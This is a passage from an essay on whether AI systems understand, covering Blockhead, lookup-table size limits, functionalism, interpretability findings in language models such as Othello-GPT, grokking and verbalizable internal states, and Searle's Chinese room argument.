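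But the echo is only part of the explanation. Block says that the same machine, with the same list, would be just as unintelligent if it came into existence by a cosmic accident and had no programmers to echo. Blockhead's defect is the extremely simple way it handles information, not its origin. Understanding therefore differs from things whose history makes them what they are. *Philosophical Foundations* notes that even a perfect copy of a Picasso is not a Picasso, while chemists accept artificial urea as urea because it has the right properties.

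Block also doesn't think that anything intelligent must work as we do. He says that if we met Martians who traded with us, wrote for our journals and made good films, it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their psychology was different. His argument rules out one way of producing answers but allows many others. He admits he can't say much about what the others have in common, beyond a certain "richness" of processing.

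A defender of the behavioural definition might object that Blockhead runs out of replies after an hour, whereas a person could go on. Block replies that the programmers can make a list for any length of time, and that people have a limit too, because they die. The defender could instead define intelligence as the ability to go on for ever, given unlimited memory and no fatigue, but that would mean distinguishing memory, motivation and language inside the system, which behaviourists want to avoid.

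### Adding twenty numbers

Even for an hour's conversation, Blockhead's list would be enormous. Block considers a figure of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, based on a rough estimate of how many twenty-word sentences make sense. Levesque (2009), the computer scientist who later proposed the Winograd schemas, argues that the list's size matters more than Block thought. *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* makes the case with a task much simpler than conversation.

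A person who can't add sits in a room with a book of instructions. Someone passes in a list of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person must pass back the sum. Book A works like Blockhead. It has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on, twenty levels deep. The person turns to the chapter for the first number, then to the section for the second, and continues through the list until they reach an entry with the right sum. Levesque agrees that the person isn't adding, and wouldn't be even if they had memorised the book.

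The trouble is that Book A can't exist. Each of the twenty numbers has 10¹⁰ possible values, so the book needs

(10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries.

Levesque allows for about 10¹⁰⁰ atoms in the universe, so each atom would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ entries. A common estimate for the observable universe is only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, which would mean 10¹²⁰ entries each. An incomplete book wouldn't help, because in 2009 engineers could build storage for at most about 10²⁰ entries, and a randomly chosen list would have one chance in 10¹⁸⁰ of being among them.

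Book B gives the right answer to every sum and is no longer than a pamphlet. It has a ten-by-ten table of the sums of any two digits, and instructions for using it. To add 7 to 85, for example, the person looks up 7 and 5 and finds 12. They keep the 2, carry the 1, look up 1 and 8, find 9, and write 92. Following further instructions, they work down each column of twenty digits and carry what is left over to the next column. This is more or less how children learn to add, and Levesque claims that anyone who memorises Book B has learned to add lists of numbers.

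Levesque also considers an intermediate case, Book C, in which the person works through the list by repeatedly using a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. He counts this as adding too, only with ten billion different "digits" instead of ten. But if the task were to add just two ten-digit numbers, the person could look up the answer in one step and wouldn't be adding. The difference is that Book B and Book C need only small changes to handle longer lists, whereas each extra number makes Book A ten billion times longer.

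Levesque concludes that nobody could get all these sums right without doing something we would call adding. If the answers don't fit in memory, one has to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together. He doesn't prove that every possible procedure would count as adding, but it is hard to think of a counterexample. He admits that nobody knows what the book would contain for open-ended conversation. He argues only that if a table of sums for twenty numbers would be too large, a table for unrestricted conversation must be too.

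The argument works only if the field has too many questions to list. Leyton-Brown and Shoham give the capitals of countries as an example of a narrow field, where a system could pass by looking up answers in a table of only about 200 lines. Even in a wide field, a few questions may come up much more often than the rest, and a system could pass a test that draws mostly on those by storing their answers.

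Levesque says that a person who has learned the method in Book B might never have heard of addition and might not realise that the symbols are numbers. In that respect they would be like the pocket calculator. To find out whether they understand more than the method, we would have to ask questions that Book B would not help with, such as how many apples there are in two baskets.

### How long could Blockhead talk?

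Shieber calculates the longest conversation that a table could handle if it had to fit in our universe. English carries about one bit of information per character, so the number of likely conversations roughly doubles with each extra character. A table that covers every likely conversation of *n* characters therefore needs about 2ⁿ entries. Storing only half of them doesn't help much, because it lets a table of the same size handle conversations only about one character longer.

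To be generous to Blockhead, Shieber supposes that the universe can store one bit in every cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres wide, the scale below which physicists think nothing could hold information. That gives about 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. Since 2⁶⁷⁰ is a little more than 10²⁰⁰, Blockhead's table could cover only about 670 characters of conversation, or 140 words. People speak about 200 words a minute, so less than a minute of talk would expose the machine. If the universe could store 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would still be about four minutes.

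*There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) adds that a huge machine would answer slowly, because signals from its distant parts can't travel faster than light. Allowing for this delay, Shieber calculates that a memorizing machine of any size could pass a test of at most about 27 seconds. For a machine with a radius of one mile that stores a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre, the limit is less than six seconds, or about 19 words. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (Shieber, 2015) remarks that a test of a few seconds is "no Turing Test at all".

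These limits apply to a machine with a reply for *every* conversation. A judge who has heard a few good replies knows only that the machine had those. To get from a sample to a general ability, Shieber uses the same kind of statistics as Leyton-Brown and Shoham. Suppose a machine replies sensibly in at least three-quarters of *k* randomly chosen tests. The probability that a machine able to handle less than half of all possible tests would do so well is at most

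e^(−*k*/16)

With 100 tests this is about 1 in 500, and with 1,000 tests about 1 in 10²⁷. The judge can then argue that the machine handles at least half of all possible conversations, which no table in our universe could do, so it must be using something other than a table. This argument requires the tests to be a random sample. If the judge keeps to topics that the programmers prepared for, even an impressive conversation may be weak evidence.

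The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has made a related argument from computational complexity, the study of how the time and memory a task needs grow with its size. A lookup table grows exponentially as conversations get longer, while a program with a real method may hardly grow at all. Aaronson thinks philosophers should take this difference seriously when they ask whether a program understands, even if both programs give the same answers.

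### Why an impossible machine still counts

Block foresaw the complaint about size and replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. Suppose someone defined a mountain as anything that rises more than a thousand metres above its surroundings. A tower two kilometres high would refute the definition even if no material were strong enough to build it, because it clearly wouldn't be a mountain. Similarly, if Blockhead would give all the right answers and understand nothing, then understanding can't be the same as giving the right answers.

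Block also suggested that the machine might be physically possible after all, if matter somewhere in the universe is infinitely divisible and can store unlimited information in a small space. Shieber answers that, according to current work on quantum gravity, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely its matter can be divided. But he accepts that Block's main point is right "in principle". He thinks passing the test is overwhelmingly strong evidence, though not logical proof, of something more than a table.

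One could defend the definition by adding a condition, for instance that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly *without* a table that grows exponentially. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed something like this to Block in 1978. Block welcomed it as a concession, because the added condition is about the system's internal workings. Shieber agrees that the condition is about internal workings, but he points out that a purely behavioural test can show that a machine meets it.

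I think both are right, because they concern different questions. Blockhead refutes the claim that understanding is simply performance. Anyone who wants to keep Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition has to either say that Blockhead understands or treat the definition as a useful convention for creatures and machines in a universe like ours. The arguments about size support the claim that performance is evidence of understanding, since a system that does well on a wide and unpredictable range of questions must have a method more compact than a list of answers.

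### Between a table and a method

A system can also combine a small table with a few tricks. Block thought a Blockhead might become feasible if it only had to do as well as most people, who get bored, misread sentences and ramble. It could use a small vocabulary, store a modest number of conversations, and fall back on tricks like ELIZA's when it had no stored reply. Such a machine would be far smaller than the ones Shieber rules out. A judge would have a good chance of exposing it with long and varied questions, but nobody has calculated how many questions that would take.

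This intermediate case is the most relevant to language models. Beckmann and Queloz say that people who deny these models any understanding are in effect treating them as real-world approximations of Blockhead. No model could hold an open-ended conversation by looking up whole conversations in a table, because the table would be too large to store. But a model might store many fragments of its training text and fill the gaps with rules of thumb and statistics about short sequences of words. Beckmann and Queloz cite research that found all of these in real models, along with more sophisticated mechanisms.

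A shortcut of this kind is compact, so arguments about storage can't rule it out. A wider test can, if it includes questions the shortcut gets wrong. The filtered problems in *WinoGrande* exposed models that had relied on cues in the wording in this way. But an examiner who doesn't know which shortcuts a model uses may leave out such questions, and then only examining the model's internal workings could show that its good answers came from a shortcut.

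## Does functionalism answer the objection?

Blockhead is a problem for behaviourists because they can't object to how it finds its replies. Functionalists can object, because they define a mental state by its causal role among inputs, outputs and other internal states. A functionalist can therefore judge a pupil's understanding by her exam answers and still hold that the understanding is the internal organisation that produces them.

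### States defined by what they do

In the 1960s Hilary Putnam compared mental states with the states of a simple machine. Suppose a machine sells tickets for £2 and takes £1 and £2 coins. Its reaction to a £1 coin has to depend on whether the customer has already put one in, so it needs two internal states:

| State | If it gets £1 | If it gets £2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | give nothing, go to B | give a ticket, stay in A |
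| B | give a ticket, go to A | give a ticket and £1 change, go to A |

State B is whatever makes the machine behave as listed in the second row. It could be the position of a cog or a charge in a circuit. Putnam suggested that pain is a state in a far larger table of this kind, and that a creature made of very different material could be in the same state.

A single table fits the mind badly, because a person has many beliefs and desires at once, while the ticket machine is in only one state at a time. David Lewis offered a more flexible version, using a combination lock as one example. A lock is "unlocked" when it is in the state that setting the right combination typically causes, and that typically causes the lock to open when someone pulls it. Different locks can reach that state by different mechanisms.

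Lewis defined mental states in the same way, but all together. Take everything people commonly accept about how beliefs, desires and pains are related to each other, to events in the world and to behaviour, and write it as one long statement, T(belief, desire, pain, …). Then put variables in place of the mental words:

there are states *x*, *y*, *z*, … such that T(*x*, *y*, *z*, …)

Belief is whatever fits the place of *x*, desire whatever fits the place of *y*, and so on. Lewis compared this with a detective who announces that X, Y and Z committed a murder and describes what each did. The listeners can work out who X is without being told a name. The method also removes the circularity in the behaviourist's account of wanting an ice cream, because the finished definition contains neither "belief" nor "desire".

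### Two pupils with the same answers

Anna has memorised a list of 1,000 subtractions and their answers, while Ben has learnt to subtract by borrowing. Their teacher asks for 403 − 168, which is on Anna's list, and both say 235.

Ben breaks up a hundred to get 3 hundreds, 9 tens and 13 ones, then takes away 1 hundred, 6 tens and 8 ones, while Anna just remembers the line.

For a functionalist, the difference that matters between Ben and Anna is how each person's internal states affect one another. When Ben sees a digit that is too small to subtract from, he goes into a state that makes him take one from the next column, whatever the digits are. His knowledge that 13 − 8 = 5 helps him with thousands of other subtractions, whereas nothing that gives Anna the answer to 403 − 168 helps her with 404 − 168. It doesn't matter to a functionalist that Ben may mutter the digits while Anna pictures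 them, or that different neurons may be at work in each of them.

New cases would reveal the difference. If 404 − 168 is not on Anna's list, she has to guess, while Ben gets 236 by the same method as before. A partial breakdown would also reveal it. Suppose Ben comes to think that 13 − 8 is 6. He will say that 403 − 168 is 236, that 53 − 28 is 26 and that 930 − 480 is 460. He will get about one in fifty three-digit subtractions wrong, all from the same slip. If Anna forgets a line, she loses one answer and keeps the other 999.

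Anna could make herself harder to catch by learning more lines. There are 500,500 subtractions of whole numbers below 1,000 whose answers aren't negative. If she learnt all of them, no question in that range would distinguish her from Ben, who needs only 100 facts about pairs of digits and a rule for borrowing. Leyton-Brown and Shoham would have to say that both understand subtraction within that scope, whereas a functionalist can say that only Ben does.

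A functionalist can therefore still treat performance as strong evidence of understanding, especially on problems nobody could have rehearsed, because people organised like Ben usually solve them and people organised like Anna usually don't. But when performance and organisation conflict, the functionalist goes by the organisation. This answers the charge that anyone who sets a performance test must be a behaviourist.

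### A nation that works like a brain

Block thought functionalism had a problem of its own. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) he imagined the government of China asking its roughly one billion people to take part in an experiment. Each person gets a two-way radio and a simple task, such as pressing a certain button when a certain signal arrives. Each person carries out one entry in a machine table that describes a human mind, though in many retellings each person does the work of one neuron instead. The radios connect the people to an artificial body, and for an hour the nation is organised the way a person's mind is.

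If functionalism is true, the nation now has a mind of its own, besides the minds of its people. Block found this hard to believe, especially for conscious experiences such as pain. The same doubt applies to understanding. If someone asks the body what 403 − 168 is, it says 235 and explains the borrowing, and the borrowing really happens as a pattern in the radio signals. But none of the people with radios needs to know that a subtraction is taking place.

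Functionalists can reply that no single neuron knows about subtraction either, and that a tiny visitor walking among neurons might doubt that a brain understands anything. Putnam had tried to exclude such cases by adding that a system with a mind can't be made of parts that have minds of their own. Block answered with another story, in which creatures far smaller than atoms fly spaceships in formations that behave exactly like ordinary matter. As you eat and breathe this matter, it gradually replaces the matter in your body. You would presumably go on thinking, even though the parts of your body would now contain creatures with minds of their own.

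Block also argued that functionalists can't define a mind's inputs and outputs without being too narrow or too broad. A definition based on human nerves and limbs excludes any creature with a different body, while an abstract one, using labels like "input 1" and "output 7", admits far too much. Block imagined a rich man manipulating the economy of Bolivia until its payments and debts had the same pattern of causes and effects as a mind. The abstract definition would imply that this economy had thoughts, which few people would accept.

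Defining the internal states raises the same difficulty. If a functionalist says that understanding subtraction means having states that carry out borrowing, the definition excludes a shopkeeper who also finds 235 by counting up from 168, adding 2 to reach 170, 30 to reach 200 and 203 to reach 403. If the functionalist accepts any internal process that leads from the question to the right answer, Anna's list also qualifies. A sensible definition lies somewhere between, perhaps requiring states that stand for quantities and a method that works for any of them. Choosing one still requires a judgement about how much internal organisation is needed, and people who disagree about that will disagree about language models.

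### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Chalmers defended part of the functionalist position in the 1990s with an argument about gradual replacement. Suppose surgeons replace one of your neurons with a chip that reacts to every signal exactly as the neuron did. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so you behave as before. The surgeons repeat this until you have no neurons left. The resulting system has the same functional organisation as your brain and says everything you would have said.

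Your conscious experience either vanished suddenly, faded, or stayed. If it vanished suddenly, a single neuron made the difference between a full conscious life and none, which seems arbitrary. If it faded, at some point you saw pale pink but sincerely said that you saw bright red. You would have been wrong about nearly everything you experienced, although your reasoning worked perfectly. Chalmers found both possibilities hard to believe and concluded that your experience most likely stayed. The surgeons could then replace each chip with a person who has a radio, so the argument also applies to a nation that copies a brain.

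Chalmers argues that organisation is enough for experience, but he does not claim that experience *is* organisation. He thinks laws of nature connect the two. The argument can also apply to grasping meaning. As chips replaced your neurons, your grasp of what "403" means would have to vanish suddenly, fade or stay.

Critics reject the premise that a rational person couldn't be so badly wrong about her own mind. Searle thinks a patient's mind could fade while the right words kept coming out. The premise may look especially weak for understanding, since Keil found that people often think they understand things when they don't. But people discover those mistakes when asked to explain, for example, how the pedals drive a bicycle. The patient whose brain is half chips would explain everything correctly, so her mistake would be much stranger. Other critics, such as Greenfield, doubt that anyone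 could make a chip that does everything a neuron does.

Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to systems that copy the detailed organisation of a brain. A language model doesn't, so a functionalist has to find out what its internal states do.

### What to look for in a language model

Beckmann and Queloz suggest looking for three kinds of understanding, each of which depends on the one before:

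- **conceptual understanding**, in which one internal state unites the many ways in which a thing can appear;
- **state-of-the-world understanding**, in which the model connects such states into facts and keeps track of changes;
- **principled understanding**, in which a compact method replaces a collection of separate facts.

They rely on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a network performs. At each stage of processing, a language model's internal state is a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers think many concepts correspond to directions in this space, and they call these directions features. The further the point lies along the cat feature, the more strongly the model is representing cats.

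A well-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Beckmann and Queloz report that Adly Templeton and colleagues found it by using a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the model's overlapping features. The feature passed three tests that matter to a functionalist.

The feature was *sensitive* to the Golden Gate Bridge, becoming active when a text named or described the bridge, in several languages, and when the model received a picture of it. A feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would react to all of these too, so the researchers also checked that this one was *specific*. Other bridges and other sights in San Francisco activated it weakly at most.

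A feature could pass both tests and still have no effect on the model's behavior. To check for a causal effect, the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum. The model then steered every conversation to the bridge. When someone asked about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, where before it had said it was an AI without one.

This is good evidence that the feature influences the model's output about the bridge. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because no normal text pushes the feature to ten times its maximum. Researchers also disagree about how reliably sparse autoencoders find the features that a model uses. And having a concept of the bridge takes little understanding, since a person might recognise the Golden Gate Bridge in any photograph without understanding how bridges stay up.

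The clearest evidence for the second kind of understanding comes from a toy model. In the board game Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves. It never received the rules or saw a board, but it learned to produce legal moves. The researchers had left out of its training every game that starts with a particular opening, about a quarter of all possible games, and it produced legal moves in those games too.

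To test whether the network had learned more than which moves tend to follow which, researchers trained simple programs called probes to read the board from its internal state. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that such a probe could classify each of the 64 squares almost perfectly as empty, holding a disc of the player about to move, or holding one of the opponent's. They and Li's team also altered the network's internal record of a disc. The network then chose moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one, which showed that it was using the record.

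### From a memorised table to a method

Another toy network is a close parallel to the example of Anna and Ben. Nanda and colleagues trained it to add numbers as on a clock face, but with 113 hours instead of 12. On this clock, 55 + 71 comes out as 13, because 126 is 13 past 113. They showed the network only some of the possible sums and never gave it a rule.

At first the network behaved like Anna. It soon got every training example right but did badly on sums it hadn't been trained on. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its score on those other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers have seen this pattern, called grokking, in other networks. In this case, they could also find out what the network had learned.

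It had learned to treat each number as a rotation. On a circle with 113 steps, it turns 55 steps and then another 71, and the wrapping round takes care of itself. To combine the two rotations, it uses the school formula

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

and the matching formula for sines. It then gives each possible answer *c* a score that is highest when turning back by *c* leads exactly to the starting point.

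One circle is not precise enough, because cosines barely change near their peak. The network therefore uses five circles, and the same number goes round each one at a different speed. To see why this helps, suppose it used only two circles, with each step counting once on the first and twenty times on the second. The scores for 55 + 71 would be as follows.

| Possible answer | Slow circle | Fast circle | Total |
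|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 19 | 0.945 | 0.925 | 1.870 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

14 scores almost as high as 13 on the slow circle, and 30 does on the fast circle. Only 13 has the top score on both, and each additional circle makes the right answer stand out more.

The researchers also gave the network the equivalent of a pupil's partial breakdown. At various points in training, they switched off the parts that carry out the rotations and measured how well the network did from memory. They then switched off everything else and measured how well the rotations did alone. The general method had formed before the scores on new sums peaked, so for a while the network was more like Ben inside than its answers suggested. The scores became nearly perfect only as training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering.

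The network developed the method only when the researchers penalised it for using large internal numbers, which pushed it towards simpler solutions. It also had just one task. The result shows that training on examples can produce a method instead of a table, but it does not show that a commercial model has methods for most of what it does.

### Shortcuts alongside the methods

Beckmann and Queloz themselves provide much of the evidence that models also use shortcuts, and they call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms.

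For example, when the commercial model Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the sum is near 92, while others work out that it ends in 5, or in 95. Together they give 95. This method differs from both the addition taught in schools and the recall of memorised sums. A rough estimate and a last digit are enough to determine the answer as long as the estimate is within 5 of it. If the estimate were 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the model might be wrong by ten, a mistake that a pupil who carried correctly wouldn't make.

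The model's descriptions of its own work are also poor. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it got the result. An examiner who relied on such explanations in order to ask fewer questions would be misled.

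Shortcuts can also override a better method. Beckmann and Queloz describe research on syllogisms, arguments such as "All A are B, all B are C, so some A are C". A model had a mechanism that followed the logical form correctly, but the model was less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, because other mechanisms reacted to the content. In the last few moves of a game, even Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its record of the board, when there are few legal moves left and cruder rules work well enough.

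People use shortcuts too, so a functionalist can't deny that a model understands just because it uses them. Beckmann and Queloz think the difference is that people can notice a shortcut failing and look for a simpler principle that covers all the cases, while models mostly lack this ability. They conclude that we can't tell from good results on a wide range of tasks whether a model relied on a unifying method or on many separate shortcuts. That seems too strong for arithmetic, where an examiner could detect a shortcut by looking for answers that are wrong by exactly ten, but it is a fair warning about subjects where nobody knows what the shortcuts are.

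### Newer evidence from larger models

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's commercial models of late 2025, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for internal states that a model could put into words if asked. For every word in the model's vocabulary, they estimated how much a small change in the internal state would affect the chance of the model producing that word, then or later. They averaged these effects over 1,000 texts to find a direction of change that tends to lead to the word in general, not just in one text. They call the states built from a few of these directions the J-space.

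One of their tests used the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8. The word "spider" isn't in the phrase or the answer, but the researchers found it in the J-space. When they replaced it with "ant" and changed nothing else, the model answered 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unspoken step like this, such a swap produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

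This result could be misleading if the direction for "ant" already contained a little of the answer "6". Gurnee and colleagues checked by swapping the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in processing than swapping the numbers, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then works out how many legs it has.

Another test comes close to Lewis's idea of a causal role. The researchers replaced the state for France with the state for China while the model answered different questions about France. The same swap made the model answer with China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. So one state combined with whatever the question asked for, as Ben's 13 − 8 = 5 combines with the rest of a subtraction. If the model had relied on a list of separate facts about France, each fact would have needed its own change.

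The swap produced the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, or 101 at double strength. It worked best with countries and badly with number words. The model may handle small numbers by other means, or the method may be poor at finding them.

In the study, Opus 4.5 also worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in its J-space in that order, and further experiments confirmed that the model used them at those stages. This is much more like following a method than guessing the final number. But the model may still use shortcuts within each step, for example by adding 4 and 17 the way Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59.

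Much of what the model does bypasses these states. The researchers gave it passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, the model said French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. According to Anthropic, Claude also "still interacted normally" when the researchers kept it from using its J-space at all, although it lost its more advanced reasoning.

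So fluent conversation is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, because a model can produce it without the states it uses to combine facts in new ways. Questions that require an unspoken step, or the use of a familiar fact for an unfamiliar purpose, better test whether those states are present and working.

The researchers were studying their own company's models, so independent checks matter. Neel Nanda, who now leads a team at Google DeepMind, wrote one of the commentaries published with Dehaene's, and he repeated some of the findings on a model whose internals anyone can inspect. The method is also incomplete, because its basic form finds only concepts that the model can express as a single token.

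### Does understanding need a body?

Some people accept all this evidence but still avoid the word "understanding", or use it only with a qualification. *Six misconceptions about large language models* distinguishes functional understanding from human-like understanding and argues that models are competent at many tasks without having "embodied, human-like minds". It advises people to describe a model's abilities in functional terms and not to treat fluent writing as a sign of beliefs or desires. Dehaene and Naccache, the neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired the J-space study, welcome the study as a landmark. But they urge caution in comparing the model with a human mind, partly because the model has no body and no lasting memory of its own past.

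A body could matter to a functionalist because of what people learn through it. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". If she can't see inside, she will expect chocolate. GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, could get this right. But when Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, the model often failed to account for her seeing the popcorn. Later researchers found that many such mistakes disappeared if the story stated that people can see what is inside a transparent bag.

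A child who has handled plastic bags doesn't need that sentence. The model lacked information the child has from experience, and this showed in its answers. But a sentence could supply that information, so having a body was not the only way to get it. Many newer models also learn from pictures, which may fill other gaps of this sort.

A functionalist would therefore treat a body as one source of the states that understanding requires. Anyone who defines understanding as requiring a body risks what Block called chauvinism, excluding a system because it is unlike us. To avoid this, they would have to identify something that only a body could contribute. If that contribution has any causal role, researchers can look for its absence in the model's behavior or internal workings.

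## Could a machine do everything right and understand nothing?

Functionalists expect a lack of understanding to show up in what a system does or in how its internal states work together. Searle thought it might show up in neither. He argued that a computer could answer every question as well as a person, whatever program it ran, and still understand nothing.

### The man in the room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to claims about a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate it, most readers say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could make the same inference by using a "script", a store of information about what usually happens in restaurants. Enthusiasts said the program literally understood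 the story.

Searle tested this by imagining that he did the program's work himself. He knows no Chinese, and he is locked in a room with some rules in English. Then:

1. He receives a batch of Chinese writing, which the people outside call the script.
2. He receives a second batch, the story, with rules for matching its symbols to those in the first batch by their shapes.
3. He receives a third batch, the questions, with rules that tell him which symbols to send back. The people outside call these symbols his answers, and they call the rules the program.

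Eventually the rules become so good, and he follows them so well, that his Chinese answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and people outside find both sets of answers equally good. But he knows the English stories are about hamburgers, while the Chinese ones are just squiggles to him.

Searle concludes that running the program doesn't make him understand Chinese, and that it doesn't make a computer understand Chinese either, because the computer has nothing that he lacks. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, as he understands French less well than English, and German less well than French. But he says that the computer understands nothing of the stories, just as his car understands nothing.

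### Why functionalists have to answer it too

A behaviourist has to say that the room understands Chinese, because its answers are right. Functionalists could dismiss Blockhead because it only looks up its replies, but Searle lets the programmers write any program. If a functionalist says that understanding subtraction requires a general method of borrowing, the programmers can put that method in the rule book, and the man will carry out every step without knowing that the symbols are numbers.

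Searle blames both behaviorism and functionalism for the belief that programs can understand. He finds "residual behaviorism" in people's trust in the Turing test. He also thinks functionalists separate the mind from the body, much as dualists do, by treating the brain's biology as unimportant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that his argument counts especially against functionalists who see the mind as an information-processing system.

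Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, restated the argument as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Programs are formal: they consist of rules for manipulating symbols by shape.
2. Minds have contents: a thought is about something, such as an election.
3. Form by itself is not content, and is not enough to produce it.
4. So running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

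Most of the dispute is about (3). Searle supports it with the room, and also by pointing out that the man could treat the Chinese symbols as chess moves, while someone looking through the window could treat them as stock market predictions. Nothing in the symbols determines which interpretation is right.

A few symbols are easy to reinterpret like this, but a whole system is much harder. Rules that give sensible answers about hamburgers are very unlikely to also give legal chess moves. This makes Searle's point less obvious but doesn't refute it, because some other consistent interpretation might still exist.

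The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland had a different objection. If you wave a magnet in a dark room, you won't see any light, but that doesn't show that light can't be electromagnetic. Similarly, we may see no understanding when a man shuffles symbols, even if understanding is made of such processes. Searle replied that electromagnetic waves have physical effects, while symbols, considered apart from any machine, have none. If a computer's hardware produced understanding, that wouldn't support the view he was criticising, which holds that the hardware doesn't matter.

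A functionalist can answer that what matters is a pattern of causes and effects in the hardware. Many materials could share that pattern, just as Lewis's locks could share the unlocked state. Premise (3) is plausible for symbols printed in a book, but it needs further argument for a running machine.

Searle's conclusion is also narrower than people often think. He denies only that a machine could think *just* by running the right program. He says that machines can certainly think, since people are biological machines, and that a silicon machine might think too.

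### Does the whole room understand?

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and his notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then contain nothing outside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Defenders of the reply can say that the man now has two systems in his head. He can correctly answer a question in Chinese about whether the customer in the Chinese story ate the hamburger, but he doesn't know the answer if you ask him in English. Searle thinks the two systems are nothing alike, because in English the man knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while in Chinese he knows only which squiggle follows which. Searle adds that if the right inputs, outputs and program were enough for understanding, we might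 have to say that stomachs understand, since we can also describe digestion as information processing.

Searle is right that his critics can't just point to the good answers, because the dispute is about whether good answers and a program are enough. But he assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing going on inside him does. The philosopher David Cole challenged this inference by imagining that each of his own neurons was conscious. The neurons would find it implausible that together they produced someone who understands English, and they would be wrong. So the man's ignorance is poor evidence about the system he is running, though neither side has shown whether that system understands.

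The room is also easy to imagine only because it leaves out most of the work the man would have to do. Suppose a language model uses each of its 100 billion numbers in one multiplication and one addition to produce a token. A man doing one operation every second would need more than 6,000 years to produce one token. We have no experience of anything like this, so we should be wary of our first impression of it. Searle could answer that doing more of the same thing doesn't turn form into content, but then he is relying on premise (3) and not on what seems obvious about the room.

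### Robots and simulated brains

According to the robot reply, the program would understand if it controlled a robot that could see, walk and hammer nails. Searle points out that this concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding, because it adds causal links with the world. He then imagines the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols the man receives come from a camera, and some that he sends out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before.

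This again relies on what the man knows. Someone who thinks that causal links give symbols their meaning can say that a symbol means "hamburger" because hamburgers reliably cause the camera to send it, even if the man doesn't realise this. In 1990, as van Duijn and colleagues explain, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system whose symbols are defined only by other symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. He agreed with Searle that symbols alone are not enough, but thought they could get their meaning from perception and action. The robot reply therefore remains a serious option, but only for those who accept that a program by itself doesn't understand.

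In the brain-simulator reply, the program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines the man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes whose connections match those between the neurons. Chinese answers come out at the end, but he thinks it would be absurd to say that the man and the pipes understand them. He argues that the program copies the pattern of the brain's activity without its power to cause understanding, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet and a simulated stomach can't digest a pizza.

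But some simulations do produce the real thing. If you simulate a pocket calculator on a laptop, you get real answers to real sums. So whether Searle is right about the pipes depends on whether understanding is more like digestion or calculation. Chalmers's argument from gradual replacement is one reason to think the pattern is what matters. Searle thinks what matters is the brain's biology, or something with the same causal powers, but he doesn't say which biological processes produce understanding or how.

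Others ask how Searle knows that other people understand Chinese, since he can only observe their behaviour. He answers that he is asking what we mean when we say people understand, not how we know that they do. This is a good answer to someone who thinks understanding is just giving the right answers, but it is less helpful for deciding what evidence of understanding we should accept.

Searle admits that if a robot behaved like a person, we would find it irresistible to attribute a mind to it, but says we would stop as soon as we learned that its behaviour came from a program. He says we attribute minds to animals partly because they have eyes, noses and skin like ours. So once we know that a machine runs on a program, Searle would not accept further good performance as evidence that it understands.

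### Does a calculator calculate?

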